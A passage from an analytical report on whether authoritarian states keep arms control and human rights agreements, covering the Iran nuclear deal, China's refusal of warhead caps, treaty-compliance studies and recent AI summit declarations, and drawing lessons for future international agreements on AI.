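Russia's view of the limits it had helped to impose had changed along with its interests. In June 2024 Russia signed a partnership treaty with North Korea whose Article 10 provides for cooperation in science and technology, including artificial intelligence.

### Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

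In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons, and to keep no more than about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium (300 kilograms measured as the gas used in centrifuges). It could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model. Most of the limits were to last ten or fifteen years. The deal was formally a political commitment, although the Security Council endorsed it.

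Few arms control agreements have been monitored more closely than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors used cameras, seals and instruments that measured enrichment in real time, and could track centrifuge parts from the workshop onwards. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost to the agency at 10.4 million euros a year, far less than the price of a single fighter aircraft. The agency's reports from January 2016 found Iran within the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water that Iran corrected by shipping some abroad.

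The United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had not found Iran in breach of the uranium limits. Iran kept to the deal for another year. It then stopped carrying out its commitments one by one, and abandoned the last of them, including the wider inspections, on 23 February 2021. In June 2022 it had the monitoring equipment removed, and the IAEA says it can never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made afterwards.

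Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants, so they saw Iran exceed the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. In October 2024, Iran had 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's governing board censured Iran that November, and Iran responded by starting up more advanced centrifuges. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium in total, nearly fifty times what the deal allowed. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reported that the 60 percent material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

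This sequence is unusually good evidence that an agreement constrained an authoritarian state, because the same government shrank its programme when the deal took effect and expanded it after the United States left. Other events also pushed Iran to expand, including sabotage and the killing of its leading nuclear scientist in 2020, so the American withdrawal does not explain the whole increase. Critics of the deal point out that its main limits would have expired by about 2031 anyway, and that Iran had still not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

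Most of what remained of the inspections in Iran has ended since June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement under the NPT, and Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, signed an agreement on resuming inspections in September, and cancelled it in November, on the day the board passed another resolution against Iran. By then, European governments had brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted.

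American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director general present to advise on verification. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Its parliament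 is debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026), and a committee chairman told the news agency Fars that parliament could quickly pass the necessary law once the leadership decided (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026).

Iran has its own reasons for hiding the uranium, so its complaint about threats may be partly an excuse. But the fear resembles the one Coe and Vaynman found in Saddam Hussein's recordings. Anyone who finds the missing uranium will also know where to strike, and inspectors had regularly visited the three enrichment plants before they were bombed.

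### China and numerical limits

China has joined the NPT, as one of its five recognised nuclear powers, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but it has never accepted a treaty limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. In 2020 it declined the first Trump administration's invitation to join talks with Russia. When New START expired, the Chinese foreign ministry said Beijing would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being because its arsenal was not comparable to those of the United States and Russia, according to NTD's *US Accuses China of Conducting Secretive Nuclear Arms Tests*. Those two countries have about 86 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

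China's arsenal is growing fast, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that it may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. That would still be below New START's ceiling, so an equal cap would probably not have restricted China this decade. China must have other reasons for refusing too. Inspections would show Washington how much of China's smaller force could survive a first strike, and a freeze at present numbers would make China's inferiority permanent. China also treats talks as something it can withhold. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest arms sales to Taiwan.

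Britain and France have no treaty limits on their warheads either, and the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) lists both France and China as expanding their stockpiles. It therefore seems normal for nuclear powers with smaller arsenals to stay outside numerical limits, whatever their form of government.

Beijing is more willing to accept principles and promises that nobody verifies. It has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in November 2026 Xi joined Trump and Putin in reaffirming that a nuclear war must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

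China's moratorium on nuclear tests shows the weakness of promises that are hard to verify. China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 but has not ratified it. In February 2026, American officials said that China had secretly carried out a small test in 2020 and used a technique called decoupling to muffle the shock. SpaceWar reported that China called the charge "outright lies" and a pretext for new American tests. An arms control expert told KRDO, an American broadcaster, that the global network of monitoring stations could miss a very small explosion. The treaty provides for further checks in such cases, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. The United States has not ratified it either, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The dispute is therefore likely to stay unresolved, and the accusation does not prove that China cheated.

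### Comparing the cases

Several of these agreements covered both activities that inspectors could see and activities they could not, which makes it possible to compare how the same country treated each.

| | With inspectors present | Without inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| **INF Treaty** | The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missile systems | Russia built a banned missile after 2001 |
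| **New START** | Russia kept the limits | Russia said it kept them, but Washington could not confirm it |
| **Chemical weapons** | Russia destroyed its declared stock | Russia kept Novichok agents, by Western accounts |
| **North Korea** | It froze its plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002 | It worked on enriching uranium |
| **Iran** | It kept the main limits until 2019, then exceeded them openly | Nobody outside knows where its enriched uranium is |

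All the secret cheating in the table took place where there were no inspectors. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have mattered less. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, but it failed to stop the Soviet programme. The Iran deal was a political commitment with thorough inspections, and it worked for as long as both sides kept to it.

Governments may let inspectors see only what they are already willing to give up, and this selection effect could explain part of the pattern. Much of Russia's chemical stock was old and dangerous to store, so Russia gave up little by destroying it. The explanation fits Iran less well, because Iran rebuilt what it had given up as soon as it thought the deal was over. It also doesn't fit the INF Treaty well, because the Soviet Union destroyed modern missiles it had recently deployed.

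Inspections did not keep North Korea, Russia or Iran in agreements they no longer wanted. North Korea left when it valued a bomb more than oil and reactors, Russia suspended New START while the United States was arming Ukraine against it, and Iran stopped complying after it lost the sanctions relief. While the agreements held, each side was getting something it could lose. The limits that lasted were also narrow and applied to things inspectors could count, such as warheads or centrifuges. The biological weapons ban depends on what a laboratory intends to do with a germ, which both sides can dispute indefinitely.

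Democracies have also left agreements. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, the Iran deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty banning landmines because they fear a Russian attack. These democracies mostly announced their exits, while Moscow and Pyongyang cheated for years as members, though it would take statistical studies to show whether this difference holds across many treaties. An open exit is easier to prepare for than cheating but can do as much damage. Iran, for example, accumulated almost all of its present stockpile of enriched uranium after the American withdrawal.

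AI has something in common with each case. Outsiders can count large data centres, as they can missiles and warheads, but limits on data centres, unlike warhead limits, would need revising as algorithms improve. Small military AI systems are closer to biological weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe place both AI and biological weapons in the same "dead zone". Russia's chemical weapons suggest that a register of data centres could cover nearly all of a country's compute and still miss a finished model, which is as easy to hide as a vial of Novichok.

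When North Korea left the NPT, it kept its reactor, plutonium and trained scientists. A state that quit an AI agreement would likewise keep the chips and knowledge it had acquired by then. A gap in monitoring left inspectors unable to work out how many centrifuges Iran had made, and a similar gap could leave them unable to count a country's chips. China's nuclear policy suggests that it would resist any agreement that froze an American lead in AI. But that lead is much smaller than the American lead in warheads, so an equal cap on new models would disadvantage China less than a nuclear freeze would and might be easier to negotiate.

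## Whether authoritarian governments break agreements more often than democracies

A handful of arms control disputes cannot show whether authoritarian governments break agreements more often than democracies, so political scientists compare many countries. Powell and Staton write in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* that democracies and autocracies both routinely violate their human rights agreements. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) cite Powell and Staton's estimate that 83 percent of the convention's members violate some part of it in an average year, and 42 percent do so systematically.

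A fair violation rate for each type of government is much harder to calculate, because democracies and dictatorships join different treaties for different reasons. Their records reflect those choices as well as their honesty.

### How a selection effect can pass for compliance

Suppose doctors let people decide for themselves whether to take a new drug, then compare the health of those who took it with the health of those who did not. Mostly sick people would take it, so the drug might look harmful even if it worked. The analogy comes from von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. With treaties the bias usually runs the other way, because the countries that need the cure least are the first to sign up:

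difference between members and non-members = effect of joining + difference that would have existed anyway

Researchers can observe only the total on the left.

Von Stein's test case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, in which a government promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports and similar transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and non-signatories did so in 76 percent. Taken at face value, the difference suggests that signing Article VIII reduced restrictions by 50 percentage points.

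But much of the change came before governments signed. In the four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF usually persuaded a government to lift its restrictions before urging it to sign.

Some reasons for signing, such as a real commitment to open markets, can't be measured directly. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signatory does. She allowed the unmeasured causes of signing to correlate with the unmeasured causes of restricting. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led governments to sign also tended to lead them away from restrictions. After this correction, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without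 them, and by almost nothing after that. She concludes that selection accounts for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that a standard model attributes to the treaty.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, dispute this. Simmons had earlier put the effect at up to 27 points. When she and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without correcting for hidden selection, the estimates rose by only about four points. Most of the gap between Simmons's earlier estimate and von Stein's came from other choices, mainly how each controlled for the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins also point out that one variable in von Stein's model predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

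They instead used matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that is similar in measured characteristics such as income, trade openness and past restrictions. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be small or very large, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. They could also match only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. About two thirds of the matched signatories were still restricting payments the year before they signed, a much higher share than in von Stein's full sample. The larger estimate may therefore apply mainly to governments that signed before they had reformed.

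Simmons and Hopkins are right that a treaty can screen out governments that don't intend to comply and still constrain those that join. A government that reforms in order to sign is also responding to the treaty. But two careful analyses of the same treaty produced very different estimates, and weapons treaties offer far less data. In a later review, Simmons writes that almost all studies of treaty effects face serious selection problems and that the remedies are highly imperfect.

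### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Selection affects arms control too. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which have more reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify. Even so, most states have legally given up nuclear weapons. Herzog (2025) points out in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that doing so has drawbacks for all of them, because nobody can predict their future security.

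Researchers disagree about how much the NPT has limited nuclear proliferation. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study is Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with otherwise very similar non-members. The yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

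CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can fully isolate the treaty's effect. A government that wants nuclear weapons hides that intention, so researchers may unknowingly match it with a government that doesn't want them. So few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two secret programmes can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest, however, that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

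Governments also inherit treaties. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the Shah, and the clerics who overthrew him remained bound by it. CSIS notes that a successor government with nuclear ambitions may find it hard to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Membership may therefore restrain a government even if it would not have joined the treaty itself.

Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, examines proliferation in stages. It finds that the nonproliferation regime discourages states without a nuclear programme from pursuing or acquiring weapons, but makes states that already have a programme less likely to reverse course. If AI followed this pattern, limits would work best on countries that had not yet begun developing it, and China and the United States already have.

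The IAEA's board has found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements under the NPT: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six had authoritarian governments when the breaches took place. But India and Israel, two democracies that wanted nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty and so could not violate it. The list of violators therefore cannot show whether authoritarian members are more willing to cheat or democracies that want a bomb are more likely to stay outside the treaty.

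### More than 200 evaluations

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the broadest survey of this research, which they and their colleagues published in 2022. A team member told the science magazine Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. These covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

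Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deep cooperation needs enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which is harder to reconcile with the arms control record, where cheating took place out of inspectors' sight. But the review left out treaties between two countries, such as New START and the INF Treaty. Many human rights bodies also rely mainly on governments' own reports, which are a much weaker check than counting warheads.

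Treaties negotiated in larger forums had weaker effects, perhaps because negotiating by consensus dilutes the text. Studies also found larger effects at signature than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating a treaty may itself influence governments, as researchers who emphasise norms would expect. Von Stein's data suggest another explanation, that governments change their policies first and then sign.

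The team used a crude method to combine results. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, they converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A large study of a small effect can therefore score higher than a small study of a large one. Some treaties also lack rigorous studies, which may partly explain the absence of a measurable effect.

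The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

### Why dictatorships join the torture convention

The UN Convention Against Torture, in force since 1987, requires its members to make torture a crime. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland (2008) compared how often governments joined it between 1985 and 1996 with how much they tortured, as reported by the US State Department and Amnesty International. On one of his two measures, none of the dictatorships without torture ratified the convention, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 percent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 percent. Among democracies, those that did not torture were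 the most likely to join.

Vreeland attributes the pattern to domestic politics. In a dictatorship with one legal party or none, most people are too frightened to resist, so the police torture fewer of them. A dictator who allows several parties faces more open dissent and uses more torture, but organised politicians also press him for concessions. Joining a convention with weak enforcement is a concession he can make without giving up much. Augusto Pinochet legalised multiple parties in Chile in 1987, signed the Convention against Torture that year and ratified it the next.

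Hollyer and Rosendorff think rulers join because they intend to keep torturing. They studied 129 authoritarian regimes over the same period, 74 of which never signed. Those that later signed scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on torture than those that never did. Under the convention, other members can prosecute or extradite a former official who took part in torture, so signing is risky for a ruler who might lose power. A ruler who signs and keeps torturing shows his opponents how determined he is to stay in power, and they become less likely to challenge him. As this theory predicts, signatories lasted longer in office than similar non-signatories. Torture also seemed to decline after they signed, possibly because they faced less opposition.

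Vreeland's theory seems to require opposition parties to demand a treaty that doesn't constrain the government, and Hollyer and Rosendorff ask why they would. Their own theory assumes that rulers feared prosecution abroad, but the case that made this threat famous, Pinochet's arrest in London, came only in 1998. Rulers who signed may also have survived long in office simply because they were already secure, and so could sign without worrying much about a trial. Both studies depend on records of torture, which governments hide, and Vreeland's two measures of it have a correlation of only 0.67.

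Vreeland's account fits only some of the four states. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1987 and China in 1988, though both were one-party states, which he would expect to stay out. North Korea, which is just as closed, has never joined, and neither has Iran.

On either theory, dictatorships can join a human rights treaty without intending to keep it. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) report that autocracies with a record of abuses are more likely than others to sign and ratify human rights agreements. This selection effect is the reverse of the one von Stein found. The treaty attracts the governments that need to change most, so comparing members with non-members would understate the treaty's benefit. If China or Russia signed a declaration against abusive AI surveillance, its signature would be poor evidence of what its police would do.

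### Single-party, military and personalist regimes

Political scientists often divide authoritarian governments into single-party, military and personalist regimes, the last being those in which one leader holds power. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) compared the three types using a database of news reports about events between pairs of countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that single-party regimes cooperated more than the others. In their view, party leaders answer to other senior figures, have less freedom to reverse policy alone, and are easier for foreigners to understand. But they counted cooperative acts, and a government can cooperate often without keeping its agreements.

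Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that a leader's public threat is credible if powerful people at home would want to punish him for backing down and can coordinate to do so, and if foreigners can see this. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, finds that regimes dominated by a party come into conflict with one another about as often as democracies do, and reports little agreement on which features make some autocracies more peaceful.

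Authoritarian rulers can also use cooperation to serve their own ends. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) review evidence that authoritarian governments use regional organisations to hold back democracy. Cottiero (2024) adds that autocrats have historically joined fewer formal organisations than democracies but cooperate strategically.

These findings suggest that China would be a more reliable partner than Russia or North Korea. The Chinese Communist Party has senior bodies and factions that could, in principle, hold a leader to a commitment, while Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un face few such checks. But China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi Jinping now dominates the party more than his predecessors did in the period Mattes and Rodríguez studied. Foreigners also find it hard to tell whether the Politburo could punish him for breaking an agreement.

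History gives further reason for caution about using regime type to predict compliance. The Soviet Union was a single-party state when it built its secret biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Regime type cannot explain why Putin kept to New START while breaking the INF Treaty.

Iran doesn't fit any of the three types well. A supreme leader has the final say, but voters choose a president and parliament from candidates vetted by a clerical council, and the Revolutionary Guard has its own military and business interests. Sharing power might make it harder for a leader to abandon a deal, but it also gives opponents more ways to undermine it, such as passing the 2025 law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

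### From other treaties to AI

Compliance with human rights treaties is a reasonable guide to whether governments would keep agreements on domestic surveillance, because breaches of either mostly harm a government's own citizens and other states lose little by ignoring them. It is a poor guide to compliance with limits on frontier AI, where a breach could threaten other states. If China secretly exceeded a cap on training runs, the United States could face a more powerful rival, so it would have a much stronger reason to respond than it has when a dictator tortures his opponents.

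Economic treaties often give rulers a direct reason to comply. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2018) finds that treaties protecting foreign investors help autocrats stay in power more than they help democratic leaders. *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation* (Mazumder, 2017) argues that autocracies start fewer military disputes as they become more central to the network of trade agreements. A limit on military AI, by contrast, would not itself attract investment, and it might weaken the forces that protect the ruler.

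The NPT is a closer parallel because it deals with secret programmes and national security. But it mainly stops countries from acquiring weapons they don't have, whereas a frontier AI agreement would have to restrain the countries already ahead. Two countries matter most for such an agreement, so averages across more than a hundred governments, most of them far less powerful, are weak evidence of what either would do.

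## What these states have signed at AI summits, and whether conduct changed

The AI texts of 2023 to 2026 are a more direct test than older treaties, although nearly all are voluntary. In the table, "yes" means a government endorsed a summit text or voted for a UN resolution.

| Text | What supporters agree to | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague military summit, February 2023** | Keep humans responsible for decisions, share good practice, develop national frameworks | Yes | Not invited | No | No | Yes |
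| **US-led declaration on military AI, 2023** | Keep a responsible human chain of command, limit bias and accidents | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Cooperate on frontier risks, encourage transparency | Yes | Not invited | No | No | Yes |
| **UN resolution on civilian AI, March 2024** | Promote safe AI that respects human rights | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection |
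| **Seoul AI summit, ministers' statement, May 2024** | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Seoul military summit, September 2024** | Assess risks, keep human control over nuclear weapons use | No | Not invited | No | No | Yes |
| **UN resolution on military AI, 2024** | Address risks, narrow gaps between countries | Yes | No | Abstained | No | Yes |
| **Paris, February 2025** | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Yes | No | No | No | No |
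| **UN resolution on military AI, 2025** | Hold informal talks in Geneva | Yes | No | Abstained | No | No |
| **UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025** | Keep human control over nuclear command systems | Abstained | No | Not against | No | No |
| **A Coruña military summit, February 2026** | Test systems, review weapons legally, keep audit trails | No | No | No | No | No |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | No concrete commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

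China has endorsed four of the seven summit texts, and the United States has endorsed five. Russia and Iran have endorsed only the New Delhi text, and North Korea has endorsed none.

A state may not have signed because it wasn't invited. In a 2023 commentary for C4ISRNET, an American defence news site, Branka Marijan of the research group Project Ploughshares noted that Russia was not welcome at The Hague or Bletchley. Russia was probably also absent from the Seoul military summit, though reports differ. The Japan Times counted it among 96 participating countries and said it had refused to back the text. But DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) also says they excluded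 it.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including Iran and Russia, as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Iran and Russia were already on the first list, which Greater Kashmir published on 21 February in *AI Impact Summit 2026 ends with New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

UN votes reveal more than summit declarations about the positions of Russia, Iran and North Korea, because these states can vote at the UN without a host's invitation. When a UN committee approved the first resolution on military AI in 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Iran abstained, according to the United Nations. Because the resolution required little of any state, Russia's opposition suggests that it would not have signed the military summit texts even if invited.

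### A Coruña

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the series three years earlier. Delegates wanted to turn the principles of the first two summits into practical steps.

Under REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), governments would conduct legal reviews of weapons that use AI, train the people who operate them, and test each system for the uses its developers intend. They would also keep records throughout a system's life so that investigators could reconstruct what went wrong. The wording is looser on risk assessments and crisis hotlines, which governments should "consider", and on information about their policies, which they should share "where consistent with national security". The document sets no deadlines and has no reporting or inspection procedure.

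Some of these steps would require little of the four authoritarian states. For example, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires China, Russia and North Korea to review new weapons. Testing and record-keeping could be more demanding. If the Chinese army updated its drones' software every week, it would have to decide which updates needed new tests and keep records that might later embarrass a commander.

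At the close, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. China and the United States did not. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reported 40 supporters. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine, but none of the five states in the table.

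Some delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies made governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind their adversaries.

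Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article explaining Beijing's decision, written by Jin Liang in Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. According to Jin, Beijing considered "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would entrench the lead of countries already ahead. Jin said China was catching up in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it. Jin added that both China and the United States considered the document incomplete and of limited practical force, and that compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

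These objections conflict, because a document with little practical force would not have restricted China's weapons development much. Jin may have been collecting reasons for a decision that Beijing made on other grounds, and a newspaper article is weaker evidence than an official explanation. But the objection about verification fits the view that limits depend on inspection.

Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control. He also said China would avoid an arms race and would keep expanding its military use of AI according to its security needs. China can judge for itself whether it is keeping such promises.

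### New Delhi

Two weeks later, many of the same governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. This time the United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the final text.

These states had little to object to in the declaration, which supports wider access to AI, training for workers, energy efficiency and international scientific cooperation. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages, and governments mostly "take note of" projects that others have set up. For example, one project shares tools for making AI trustworthy, but no government has to use them. On security, the signatories agree that understanding the risks better "remains important". The declaration does not mention weapons, surveillance or loss of control over AI systems. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no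 binding steps* (2026) also found no concrete commitments in it.

The United States, which had refused to sign the summit statement in Paris a year earlier, endorsed the New Delhi declaration without coming to favour international rules. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used his speech to reject centralised oversight and encourage other countries to build on American technology. Endorsing the declaration did not require Washington to change that policy.

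The same is true of Russia and Iran. In 2023 Marijan predicted that Russia would avoid even voluntary documents because it wanted no regulation of emerging technology. Russia's signature in New Delhi contradicts the prediction but not the reasoning behind it, since the declaration regulates nothing.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that delegates had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever. The official outcome did not cover those subjects. The summit may have had some value not reflected in its declaration if these private discussions influence later negotiations, as supporters of the norms view would expect, but so far that is only a possibility.

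### Whether support falls as demands rise

The attendance figures allow a rough test of whether governments become less willing to sign as a text demands more.

| Summit | Countries taking part | Countries endorsing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, 2023** | 80 | 57 | 71% |
| **Seoul military summit, 2024** | More than 90 | 61 | About two thirds |
| **A Coruña, 2026** | 85 | 35, later 45 | 41%, later 53% |
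| **New Delhi, 2026** | About 118 | 86, later 90 | 73%, later 76% |

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023) gives the number of governments that took part at The Hague, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives the number that endorsed. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives both figures for Seoul, and Millennium Post's *AI for All* gives the attendance at New Delhi. Bletchley cannot be included in this comparison because its hosts invited a small group and every country present endorsed the declaration.

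At first sight, governments were more willing to endorse texts that called for less. The Hague text called on governments to keep humans responsible and exchange good practice, and China endorsed it. A smaller share of participants endorsed the later military texts, which were more detailed. The New Delhi declaration called for almost nothing, and the largest share endorsed it.

However, the texts became less demanding in some respects. At Seoul, governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in decisions on using nuclear weapons, GZERO Media (2024) reported. The A Coruña text has no such promise. RSIS points out that it also omits two other proposals from the expert commission that advised the summits, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. A Coruña lost supporters even though its organisers had removed the nuclear promise, one of the most sensitive points.

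The United States also changed presidents between the two summits. It endorsed the Seoul text under Biden and rejected the A Coruña text under Trump. Its UN votes suggest that the change of president mattered more than the wording. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one a year later. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the later resolution as asking governments to address the risks and meet for three days to exchange views. The American delegation said that this could lead to a global regime of "centralized control", but a request for a three-day meeting can hardly explain the reversal.

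Two votes on the same day in December 2025 are a fairer comparison because the voters and the political climate were the same. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 167 states supported the general resolution on military AI and 5 opposed it. The other resolution, which demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, the United States, Britain and France voted no. RSIS finds that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

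Britain and France had accepted human control over nuclear weapons at Seoul. They may have been willing to make that promise themselves but unwilling to let the General Assembly demand it. The subject also matters, because a resolution on nuclear command affects a handful of governments much more than the rest, and those governments did not support it.

The evidence supports a modest claim that governments, democratic or not, are less likely to support a text that affects something they value. Downs and colleagues would call this a selection effect. Signatures on the weaker texts are therefore poor evidence that Russia, Iran or China would accept the stronger ones.

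### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both for civilian AI. It did so without a vote, according to the list of votes from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). In March 2024 it had also adopted without a vote an American resolution on civilian AI, which more than 120 other states had backed beforehand, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). A government that lets a resolution pass without a vote does not necessarily endorse every sentence in it.

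By the time the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States had come to oppose the panel. The US called for a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Russia and China voted for the panel, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The members serve until February 2029, the United Nations reports.

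Supporting the panel did not commit Russia or China to any limit, since its members study AI and have no power over governments. Brookings reports that the panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately left policy recommendations out of the first report because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind.

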